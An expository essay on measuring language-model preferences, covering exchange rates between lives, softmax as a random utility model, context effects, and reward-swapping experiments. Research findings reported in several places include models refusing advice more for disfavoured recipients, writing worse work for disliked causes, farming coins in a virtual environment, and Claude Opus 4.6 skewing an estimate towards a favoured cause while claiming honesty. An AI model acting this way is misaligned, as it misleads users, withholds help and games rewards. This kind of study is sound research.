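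An exchange rate that falls between tested quantities depends on the curve fitted to the utilities. Suppose saving one American has a utility of 0, saving a hundred Americans 2, and saving one Japanese person 1. The ordering shows only that the exchange rate lies between 1 and 100 Americans per Japanese person. A logarithmic curve through the two American points puts it at 10, a square-root curve at about 30 and a straight line at 50.5. Testing more quantities would narrow this range, but the calculation would still rely on distances between utilities, which an ordering does not provide.

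A logarithm also has no value at zero. As N approaches zero, utility falls without limit, so saving nobody would be infinitely bad. The curve therefore can't provide the true zero needed to say "ten times as much".

The slope has a surprising effect on the size of the rates. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

e^((b₁ − b₂)/a),

which grows quickly as a shrinks. Suppose the gap between one Japanese and one American life is 0.7, in units where the difference between two utilities has a variance of 1. By Thurstone's formula, the model then saves the Japanese person about 76 per cent of the time. If a is 1.5, the exchange rate is about 1.6. If a is 0.3, it is about 10. With a at 0.3, the model picks two lives over one life from the same country only about 58 per cent of the time. So a large exchange rate may show that a model strongly favours one group, or that it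 hardly attends to how many people are saved. The headline figure does not separate the two.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers came closer to measuring an indifference amount directly. They had the model choose between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum later. For each delay from 1 to 60 months, they tried many later sums and fitted a smooth curve to estimate the sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. This estimate still depended on a fitted curve, but it fell between closely spaced offers of a single good. GPT-4o's discounting followed a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then levels off, as human discounting often does. The ten-for-one claim could be checked in the same way, by directly varying the number of American lives offered.

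### News, actions and time to think

Critics also questioned how the models interpreted the choice. The models were asked which of two observations implies a better world, so they were comparing two pieces of news rather than two actions. A report that someone in Texas survived malaria may also mean that the disease has started spreading in the United States, so a sensible reader might rank it below the same report from Nigeria without valuing Texans any less. One critic reworded the question so that exactly one of the two outcomes would happen, depending on the model's choice, and found much smaller differences between nationalities and between religions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

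Mazeika replied that the team had meant the prompts as news, which the model should judge against an assumed baseline. Some versions described people "who would otherwise die", which makes the alternatives clearer, and he reported that the utilities barely changed. He thought the malaria example did not apply because the experiment referred only to "terminal illness", which is common everywhere. The two sides didn't agree on which wording had produced the published figure.

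He also said that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, which would mean treating lives in different countries nearly equally. He compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people, and accepted that the models do not have a single utility function. In his view, a model's rating of an outcome depends on how much computation it can use on the question.

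If reasoning reveals what the model would do in a decision that matters, the ten-for-one rate is a quirk of quick answers. But many deployed systems do answer quickly, and those answers have effects too. Under the exchange-rate formula, reasoning could have moved the rate towards 1 by reducing the gap between countries, or by making the model give more weight to the number of lives, which raises a.

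### The same choice inside a different task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into seven languages, altered spelling and punctuation, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, but the model's task was the same in every version.

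In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) presented the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and in a neutral version with no writing task. One line before the options described the setting, and another after them told the model to reason within it before choosing A or B. They tested five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and collected over 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

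One experiment provided a benchmark for noise by having the models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of comparisons between contexts, while rewording the question did so in 10 per cent of tests and changing the temperature in 5 per cent.

The other experiment used 50 outcomes, on human life, money, animals, AI systems, world events and the model's own survival. With so few outcomes, the researchers could ask about every pair instead of a sample. They fitted Thurstone's model separately in each context. The choices determine the utilities only up to an added constant, so the researchers set the utility of "no change" to 0 in every context.

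The 50 outcomes kept a similar order across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 means the same order. But an average of 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Outcomes about world events, such as nuclear war, moved least, and those about animals, human life and self-preservation were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

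Trhlik and colleagues define exchange rates differently, dividing the fitted utility of outcome A by that of outcome B and ignoring the sign. This ratio is meaningful because both utilities are differences from a shared zero, "no change", and an interval scale preserves ratios of differences. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Across models, this figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

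Taking the largest and smallest of five estimates exaggerates the shift, since noise alone would make them differ. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55. The most extreme figures are probably even less reliable. In Mistral Small 4, one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of more than 155, which can easily happen when the calculation divides by an outcome's utility that is close to zero.

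The ratios compare utilities, so they are not the rates at which a model would trade one good for another. Trhlik and colleagues found that the ratio between a human life and a large sum of money varied 1.89-fold across contexts, and concluded that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. But suppose a million dollars has a utility of 1, a hundred million has 1.5, and utility rises logarithmically between them, so that ten million has 1.25. If a life has a utility of 1.5 in one context and 1.25 in another, its ratio to a million dollars falls by only a sixth, while its price falls from a hundred million dollars to ten million. The price of a life could therefore vary much more than the reported ratios, or less if the utility of money rises more steeply.

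### The model, or the model in a context

A model's broad ordering of outcomes survives translation, rewording and a change of task, and it predicts most choices that were not used in the fitting. This is evidence that the preferences belong to the model. The finer details of the ordering change with context, which is evidence that preferences belong to a model in a particular context. Both findings would follow if an outcome's utility had one part that stays the same everywhere and another that depends on the task. Suppose three outcomes have stable parts of 10, 2.0 and 1.9, and a task can move any of them by up to 0.3. The first outcome comes top in every context, but the other two can swap places. Rankings of a list that includes nuclear war and a one-dollar gift would therefore correlate highly across contexts, even though a comparison between lives in two countries would be unreliable.

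People also usually want to know about the details, such as whether a model favours one nationality, or its own survival over a stranger's, rather than obvious preferences such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease over a nuclear war. A model may rate the outcomes in these detailed comparisons almost equally, so their utilities need to be reported with the task used to measure them, just as the boiling point of water needs to be reported with the pressure. This applies to the neutral prompt too. Trhlik and colleagues found that its rankings differed from the others more than those of any context except Reddit, and that it drew out formal, essay-like reasoning.

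A defender of model-level preferences can argue that the writing tasks didn't measure the model's own preferences, because a model drafting a Reddit post may pick the option that suits the forum, just as a speechwriter argues for a client's position. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. The objection has some force, but it also applies to the neutral prompt, where the model may be guessing what the questioner wants to hear. The defender would need independent evidence of which answers are the model's own.

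The opposite mistake is to treat the model as a separate chooser in each context. Like splitting Maurice's options, this removes every contradiction but makes claims about the model impossible to refute. A more testable approach is to measure utilities in many contexts and report how much of each utility difference stays the same across them.

The answer matters in practice for the second half of utility engineering. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. On questions not used in training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Those questions had the same two-option form as the training ones, so the result doesn't establish that the new preferences would hold when the model writes a news article or a Reddit post.

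## Reading preferences from output scores instead of choices

Asking a language model the same question twenty times gives only a rough estimate of how often it would pick each option. But the model computes a score for every possible answer before it gives one, and anyone who runs an open model, whose parameters are public, can read those scores directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat the scores as utilities and test whether they behave that way.

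### How scores become choices

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax rule converts the logits into probabilities. A token i with logit uᵢ has the probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature, τ, is a setting that the operator controls. At a low temperature the model nearly always produces the token with the highest logit, and at a high one its choices become more even.

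This is Luce's ratio rule with strengths exp(u/τ), and it is also exactly a random utility model. Give each token the utility

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ,

where the εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The token with the largest U then wins with exactly the softmax probability.

We can see why by defining Tᵢ = exp(−Uᵢ/τ), so that the largest utility gives the shortest time. If ε is a standard Gumbel draw, exp(−ε) is an exponential waiting time, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. Each Tᵢ is therefore an exponential waiting time with rate exp(uᵢ/τ). When these waiting times are independent, the probability that a given one is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

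Some software draws tokens this way. The method in *FlashSampling* (2026) adds Gumbel noise to the logits and picks the token with the largest result, without computing the probabilities. Economists call the same model the conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden introduced in 1972. They have to infer people's utilities from choices, whereas researchers can read the corresponding logits directly from an open language model.

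### What an unknown temperature hides

Suppose the logit for answer A is 1.2 higher than the logit for answer B. At temperature 1 the odds of A against B are exp(1.2), or about 3.3 to 1. At temperature 0.5 they are exp(2.4), or about 11 to 1, although the logits haven't changed. A tester who sees only the 11-to-1 odds can't tell a gap of 1.2 at temperature 0.5 from a gap of 2.4 at temperature 1. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* makes the same point about logit models in general, where the data identify only the product of the scale and the utilities.

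Choices at an unknown temperature therefore determine utility differences only up to scale, so they give an interval scale. If A's utility is 1.2 above B's and B's is 0.6 above C's, the tester will find that the first gap is twice the second, provided the temperature was the same throughout. A tester who knows the temperature or reads the logits also learns the size of each gap, and only the zero point remains arbitrary.

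### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models make a series of choices between two annual investment portfolios, A and B, without a reasoning step. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies) of both portfolios. The models had to answer with only a letter, and the prompt ended just before that letter, so the next token was the choice.

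They assumed that the utility of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, is

V = μ − βR, where R = μ² + σ².

A positive β means risk aversion, and a chooser with β = 0 cares only about the expected return. They also assumed that an option's logit is κV plus a constant shared by every token in the prompt. The constant κ converts utility into logits. Subtracting the two options' logits removes the shared constant:

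u(A) − u(B) = κ(μ(A) − μ(B)) − κβ(R(A) − R(B)).

For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the gap on the left for 680 pairs of portfolios and fitted the two slopes by regression. Dividing one slope by the other gives β. For the five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they asked about 400 pairs in both orders, 20 times each, and fitted the same expression to the choices. The slopes are then κ/τ and −κβ/τ. The temperature τ cancels in the division, so a tester can estimate β from choices without knowing τ.

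A model might have to choose between a portfolio that returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 and one that returns 14 per cent with a standard deviation of 40. The riskier portfolio has the higher utility if β is below 6/1,332, or about 0.0045. By the fitted formula, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, chooses the riskier portfolio at odds of about 1.8 to 1. Google's Gemma 2, with a β of 0.0079, chooses the safer one at about 3 to 1.

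All twelve models came out risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. One possible reason is that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion, as Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found across 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker*.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the sign of β. Mistral's Ministral 3 has the highest β, but its estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under each of two other wordings of the same question. Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) went from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with one rewording and to 0.0002, which is close to risk-neutral, with the other. Llama's estimate therefore varied more with the wording than the twelve models differed from one another. The standard error of 0.0004 for its original estimate does not include this variation, because it reflects only how well the formula fits one wording. Reading logits removes sampling noise, but the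 estimates still depend on the prompt.

### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster also ran six checks that correspond to axioms of choice. Every model passed two perfectly. All preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and all switched preference at some point as one portfolio improved step by step past another. The completeness check measures how much probability a model puts on the permitted letters, not whether it can compare the options. Ten models scored above 0.96 on this check, and Llama 3.1 (70B) scored lowest at 0.76.

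The table gives the other three checks, where 1 is a perfect score, next to the estimates of β.

| Model | β | Identical options | Transitivity | Dominated option added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
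| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

In the identical-options check, A and B are the same portfolio. A model scores 1 if it splits its probability evenly and 0 if it always gives the same letter. Most of these models almost always gave the same letter. The transitivity check uses sets of three portfolios in which the model ranks the first above the second and the second above the third, or the reverse in both cases. It measures how often the model's comparison of the first and third agrees with that order, which would happen half the time by chance.

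The last column reports a test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the odds between two existing options. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. A score of 0.5 means the odds between the original two changed by a factor of three, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15.

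Preferences can be almost perfectly transitive despite these failures, because transitivity depends only on which option is ahead, while independence depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose A leads B by 3 logits, and adding the bad third option shrinks the lead to 0.3. The odds of A over B fall from 20 to 1 to about 1.35 to 1, which gives a score of 0.13, but A is still ahead and no cycle arises.

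The order of the options has so little effect on transitivity because Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged out the advantage of position. Suppose portfolio X is worth 1 more than Y to the model, and being shown first adds 1.5. X wins by 2.5 when it comes first and loses by 0.5 when it comes second, so its corrected lead is 1. Preferences corrected this way can be perfectly transitive even though the model picks whichever portfolio it sees first.

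Position bias affects choices between different portfolios as well as identical ones. Buchanan and Foster see no economic consequence in the identical case, since the buyer gets the same thing either way. In the open models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both risk and return. It decided 14 per cent of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42 per cent when the two portfolios had equal utility by the fitted formula. The choices that trade risk against return matter most to someone who delegates investment decisions, because they depend on the model's attitude to risk.

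### Irrelevant alternatives

Within one prompt, softmax guarantees independence, since the odds between two tokens depend only on their own logits. Listing a third portfolio changes the prompt, so the model computes every logit afresh and the odds between the first two portfolios can change.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured the size of this effect in text classification. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Adding one option typically changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even an unrelated option that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability changed the odds. When they read the probabilities of the option names from a small open Qwen model, the typical factor was 2 to 3. Reading probabilities directly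 was the least stable of the methods they compared, because the list of options is part of the text that the model scores.

A third system, which scored each option without seeing the others, kept the odds almost fixed. But when Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the probability it assigned to the right answer fell. Choice theorists illustrate this problem with a commuter who takes the car and the blue bus equally often. If the company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, Luce's rule keeps the odds between car and blue bus even and gives all three options a third of the trips, although a sensible commuter would still drive half the time.

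A violation of independence is thus not always a mistake. Buchanan and Foster designed their third portfolio to be worse than both of the others and not a near-copy of either, so that this justification would not apply. Adding it could still reasonably change the model's judgement if the model took the list of portfolios as a hint about what the investor wanted, but a fifteen-fold change in the odds is hard to explain that way.

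### Installing a known preference

Buchanan and Foster tested the estimator on known values of β by retraining Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two targets, 0.0001 and 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they computed the logit gap that the target implied and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between that gap and the model's actual gap. On new pairs, the estimator returned 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are more than three standard errors from their targets, although Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie inside the 95 per cent confidence intervals. The differences are too small to matter in practice.

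The retrained models also treated identical options almost evenly, with scores of about 0.99. Training had included extra penalties for position bias, for cycles and for reacting to dominated options, so good scores on those checks are partly a result of training on them. Without the full set of penalties, training towards the same two values of β lowered the independence score from 0.92 to 0.59 and 0.36. With the full set, the score was 0.80 for the higher β and 0.95 for the lower. The result shows that the estimator can recover a preference of the assumed form, but it is no evidence that an untrained model's logits express one.

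### Is a score a preference?

In their conference slides, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (2026), Buchanan and Foster call the match between softmax and the conditional logit a formal equivalence rather than a metaphor. The mathematics is correct, but it applies to every token a language model writes. After "The capital of France is", for example, the logit for "Paris" is far above the logit for "Lyon". By the same theorem, the model has a higher random utility for Paris, though few people would call this a preference.

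The equivalence always holds, so it provides no evidence about preferences. The claim that an option keeps its utility when the prompt changes could be false, and the evidence for it is mixed. The models' order of preference was mostly stable after averaging over option positions, but the strength of preference changed with the set of options offered, much as exchange rates between outcomes changed with the writing task. These checks support using the logits for little more than ranking options, even though the logits are precise numbers.

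Logits contain detail that a feasible number of choices would miss. A gap of 7 between two options' logits means odds of about 1,100 to 1, and a gap of 10 means about 22,000 to 1, yet twenty answers would almost certainly look the same in both cases. But anyone with unlimited samples at a known temperature could recover the same gaps from the choices alone, so a logit is a very precise record of a disposition to choose. Someone who follows Bridgman and defines preferences by choices can accept logits as a measure of preference. A realist, who thinks that preferences cause choices, needs to look for the preferences earlier in the computation.

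Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for internal representations of preference in two open models. They fitted utilities to the models' choices between tasks, then searched the models' internal activity for a direction that predicted those utilities. They required the direction to predict preferences on new tasks, to track changes in how the model evaluated a task, and to alter choices when they pushed the activity along it. An output logit meets the last condition by definition, because raising the logit for A makes A more likely. In Gemma 3 (27B), pushing along the internal direction raised the share of choices going to a given task from about 1 to 99 per cent. In the larger Qwen 3.5 (122B), the direction predicted choices, but pushing along it had no comparable effect. Researchers at Anthropic found that internal representations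 of emotions both predicted and shifted Claude's choices between pairs of activities. These results are better evidence of a preference in the realist's sense than any logit, though so far they cover few models.

### Models that reason first

Buchanan and Foster describe what they measure as the default preference that a model brings before it reasons. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and for several of the leading ones a tester cannot switch this off. The probability of choosing A is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

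P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(A given r),

where r is one possible piece of reasoning. By the time the model reaches the answer, the reasoning has usually settled it, so the final logits mostly repeat a conclusion. Suppose three-quarters of the possible reasoning texts end in favour of A and the rest in favour of B, each with a final gap of 7. The model picks A about 75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1, but no single run would show a gap near that. The simple effect of temperature also disappears, because changing it alters which reasoning the model writes as well as the final choice.

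When Buchanan and Foster had four open models explain their reasoning before answering, β fell by more than 40 per cent in two of them and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The advantage of the first position persisted, and in Llama 3.1 (8B) it grew from about 4.5 to 14 units of utility.

These were small models. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 units of game currency or nothing. The sure amount at which OpenAI's full-size models became indifferent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on the grid of payments used. Earlier models came closer to neutrality when they explained their thinking than when they answered directly. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value, which does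 not depend on how the question is phrased. In the experiments by Tak and colleagues, small models that answered without reasoning also often barely responded to expected value. However, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found no systematic difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models in how much the framing of a gamble affected them.

If the calculation explanation is right, a one-token test of such a model would measure a habit that the model overrides when it reasons before answering. But calculation can't explain everything. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, yet for gambles worth $10 million on average it would accept a sure sum about 8 per cent below the average payout.

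## Swapping rewards to see whether preferences change behaviour

A language model can pick one outcome over another by writing a single letter, but people also show what they want by working harder for it. Researchers test whether models do the same by keeping a task fixed and changing only the outcome offered for success. For example, if a model ranks saving sixty giraffes well above saving one jellyfish, a tester can have it write an essay on the same topic once for each prize, then ask judges who don't know about the prizes which essay is better. If neither prize leads to better essays, the two outcomes are equal as incentives, even though the model ranked them far apart.

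### Why agreement between procedures matters

Under Bridgman's principle, choices and effort should be treated as measures of two different quantities until their results agree. A tester therefore needs to compare a ranking of choices with the results of a second procedure before calling it "what the model wants".

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) takes this approach from research on animal welfare. Scientists can't ask animals what they like, so they might instead test whether an animal will push through a weighted door to reach food. Any single measure is easy to dismiss as invalid, but if several independent measures correlate across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they all track the same thing.

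The argument depends on the measures being independent, since two prompts with nearly the same question will produce matching answers whatever causes them. Disagreement between measures is also ambiguous. Tagliabue and Dung point out that a negative result in their own tests can mean either that the state is absent or that the measure doesn't suit the system.

### Competing for a preferred outcome

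Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman ran the reward-swapping experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and six Chinese models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices well and rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved within each religion, country or species.

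The models then entered competitions to write a persuasive essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure, or an English translation of a Chinese passage. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. The outcomes could differ in number as well as kind, so the better prize might be a thousand lives and the worse one a single life.

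Three other language models judged each pair of entries in both orders without seeing the prizes. They could declare a tie, and the majority decided. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in ties. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the rest, which is indistinguishable from chance, and no model did reliably better on any of the four tasks.

This result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't recognise better writing, so Zhou and Ackerman ran the same tasks with other changes to the prompt.

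| Prompt tested | Compared with | Win rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as prize | Less preferred outcome as prize | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Preferred outcome as prize | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6 | 45.7–51.4 |
| Plea for maximum effort | Same prompt without the plea | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
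| Harmful cause as prize | Competition with no stated prize | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

By Thurstone's formula, the plea's win rate of 76.8 per cent corresponds to a quality gap of roughly 0.73, in units of the spread in a single comparison, and the prize's 51.2 per cent to a gap of roughly 0.03. The top of the prize's interval, 53.6 per cent, corresponds to 0.09, about an eighth of the effect of the plea. So the prize may have a small effect, but not one close to that of telling the model to try harder.

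However, the plea is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. It shows that the models could do better work, but not that any prize could get them to do it. The harmful causes, such as research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, are a closer comparison because they appeared in the same place in the prompt as the preferred outcomes. After removing outright refusals, Zhou and Ackerman found that the remaining entries were worse than those written for no stated prize, especially the grant abstracts, which won only 29.9 per cent of comparisons. Essays written for harmful causes were also about 15 words shorter on average. But the researchers had picked these causes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the effect may come from that training and not from anything the fitted utilities measure.

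If utilities had a weak effect on effort, a wider gap between the two prizes should have produced a higher win rate. There was no reliable trend, although the win rate was 57.3 per cent in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps. In the post *do llms have desires*, Ackerman traces that figure to the policy prizes. The models seem to have written worse for the policies they ranked lowest, such as a total ban on abortion, but no better for the ones they ranked highest than for an unspecified prize. This suggests that strong dislike can lower the quality of a model's work. A model that writes badly for a cause it dislikes may also score below its ability on a test.

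Allowing the models to reason before writing essays didn't change the main result. Prizes also didn't reliably affect scores on standard tests. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 per cent when offered preferred outcomes, 59.5 per cent when offered less preferred ones and 57.3 per cent when offered no prize. These test scores are weak evidence, because Ackerman reports that strong pleas for effort didn't improve scores on such tests either, which is why he and Zhou chose writing tasks.

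### Advice, refusals and reading tests

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether preferences affect several kinds of behaviour in five unnamed leading models. Each model compared every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and separately ranked 36 of them in a single answer. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. When asked for alphabetical order instead, the models sorted the names almost perfectly, and that order was unrelated to their preferences.

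In new conversations, a user said they had won $1,000 in the lottery and asked which of two recipients to give it to. The models' advice closely followed their earlier rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But the two tests were hardly independent, because the rankings came from asking which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world". Anyone who picks a recipient on those grounds will usually recommend donating to it. The result is better evidence that the models have stable opinions about charities than that they want to see them funded.

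Refusals provide a more independent check, since nobody asked the models to refuse according to their preferences. Models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times until they got a usable answer. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also called donating a personal decision in only 51 to 61 per cent of refusals for the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients, compared with 96 to 99 per cent for the highest-ranked quarter. A user who asked about a low-ranked recipient would get less help without knowing why.

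The performance test came closer to swapping rewards. A user asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a passage of text and promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named recipient if the answer was right. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 on the main set of 9,427 questions. Two others showed no relationship between accuracy and preference. The fifth tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, though this was statistically significant only on a smaller set of questions.

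Even the model with the 0.64 correlation showed only a tiny effect. Its accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for its least preferred recipient to 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, a gain of about 64 correct answers. A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises. On harder tasks, which required the models to use tools or solve security puzzles, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect in any model, but they tested only ten recipients per model and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

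Measured preferences can also fail to predict choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict play in the final round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. Predicted and actual play differed most consistently in the money the model earned for itself.

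### Rooms, letters and coins

Tagliabue and Dung compared what models said they liked with where they went. They asked three Claude models an open question about what they would like to discuss, in three wordings, 100 times each. Claude Opus 4's most common keyword changed with the wording. It was "liminal" when the model was invited to talk about anything, "consciousness" when it was asked what it would most like to talk about, and "understanding" when the prompt added "given complete freedom". The researchers combined the leading topics from all three wordings.

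They then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. After a tour of all four, the model could move around and read whatever it liked. In some sessions, the model started with 200 coins, and after the fourth letter, entering a room cost 20 coins for the favourite topics, 2 for the criticism and 10 for the others. In other sessions, entering a room earned coins, 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for the criticism. The table shows the percentage of letters that came from the favourite-topic room, and the average number per session from the criticism room. Reading evenly from all four rooms would give 25 per cent.

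| Model | Favourites, free entry (%) | Favourites, entry costs coins (%) | Favourites, entry earns coins (%) | Criticism letters, free entry | Criticism letters, entry earns coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0 | 36.4 | 32.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7 | 27.7 | 24.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.0 | 27 | 19 | 2.4 | 5.8 |

When entry was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 spent much of their time on the topics they had named as favourites, while Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference. When the criticism room offered the highest reward, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics, but the other two models switched to the criticism.

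Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold difference in price should have driven reading in the favourite room close to zero, since people typically buy about 1 per cent less of a good for each 1 per cent rise in its price. They conclude that even a share of 25 per cent reveals a strong preference. But, as they acknowledge, this inference requires the coins to be worth something, and the models never learned what the coins were for. The prices also did little to constrain the models. One payment let a model read as many letters as it liked, and in every session with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins. The percentages also include the first four letters, which the models read before any prices applied, so the table understates how far the coins changed their behaviour.

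The rewards created a different problem because models earned coins for entering a room, whether or not they read anything there. Models discovered that they could collect coins by repeatedly entering and leaving the criticism room. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes this way, while in one session Opus 4 resolved to stop visiting rooms just to accumulate coins. The coins clearly affected behaviour, but a model that enters and leaves without reading isn't weighing its favourite topics against money.

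The models' self-reports were much less stable than their movements. In a second experiment, the researchers gave four models a standard wellbeing questionnaire with 42 statements and possible scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when the prompt asked it to put its answer in a block of code, although its scores normally varied by only about 5 points between runs. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate a short fictional dialogue. Answers were mostly consistent within each version of the prompt, so consistent answers to one version of a questionnaire are poor evidence of a stable underlying state.

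### Rewards that did change behaviour

Other experiments have found that the consequences of a model's answer can influence that answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers then swapped the causes and compared the estimates. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause, though the user had asked for the most accurate figure. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its figure several times until it reached 36 million, insisting throughout that it was being honest.

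In the estimation tasks, unlike the writing competitions, the model could get the good outcome just by naming a suitable number. The task looked like a calculation but was still a choice between answers, and did not require better work.

A further experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to measuring effort. They told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up, changing only the recipient. The number of attempts rose with how much the models said they would like a donation to that recipient, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the best evidence so far that some models try harder for outcomes they favour. However, the result is exploratory, and the recipients included political organisations as well as charities. The researchers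 excluded refusals, but a model with doubts about a payment might also comply and then take the first error as a reason to stop, which would look like low effort even if the model had no interest in the outcome.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a link between preference and effort. Across more than 1,300 tasks, the five models tested tended to choose the tasks they rated as more motivating, and they put more effort into those tasks and did them better. But the task itself varied in this study. Ackerman objects that a model's rating of how much it likes a task may be a forecast of how well it will do. The link therefore doesn't show that liking a task makes a model do it better.

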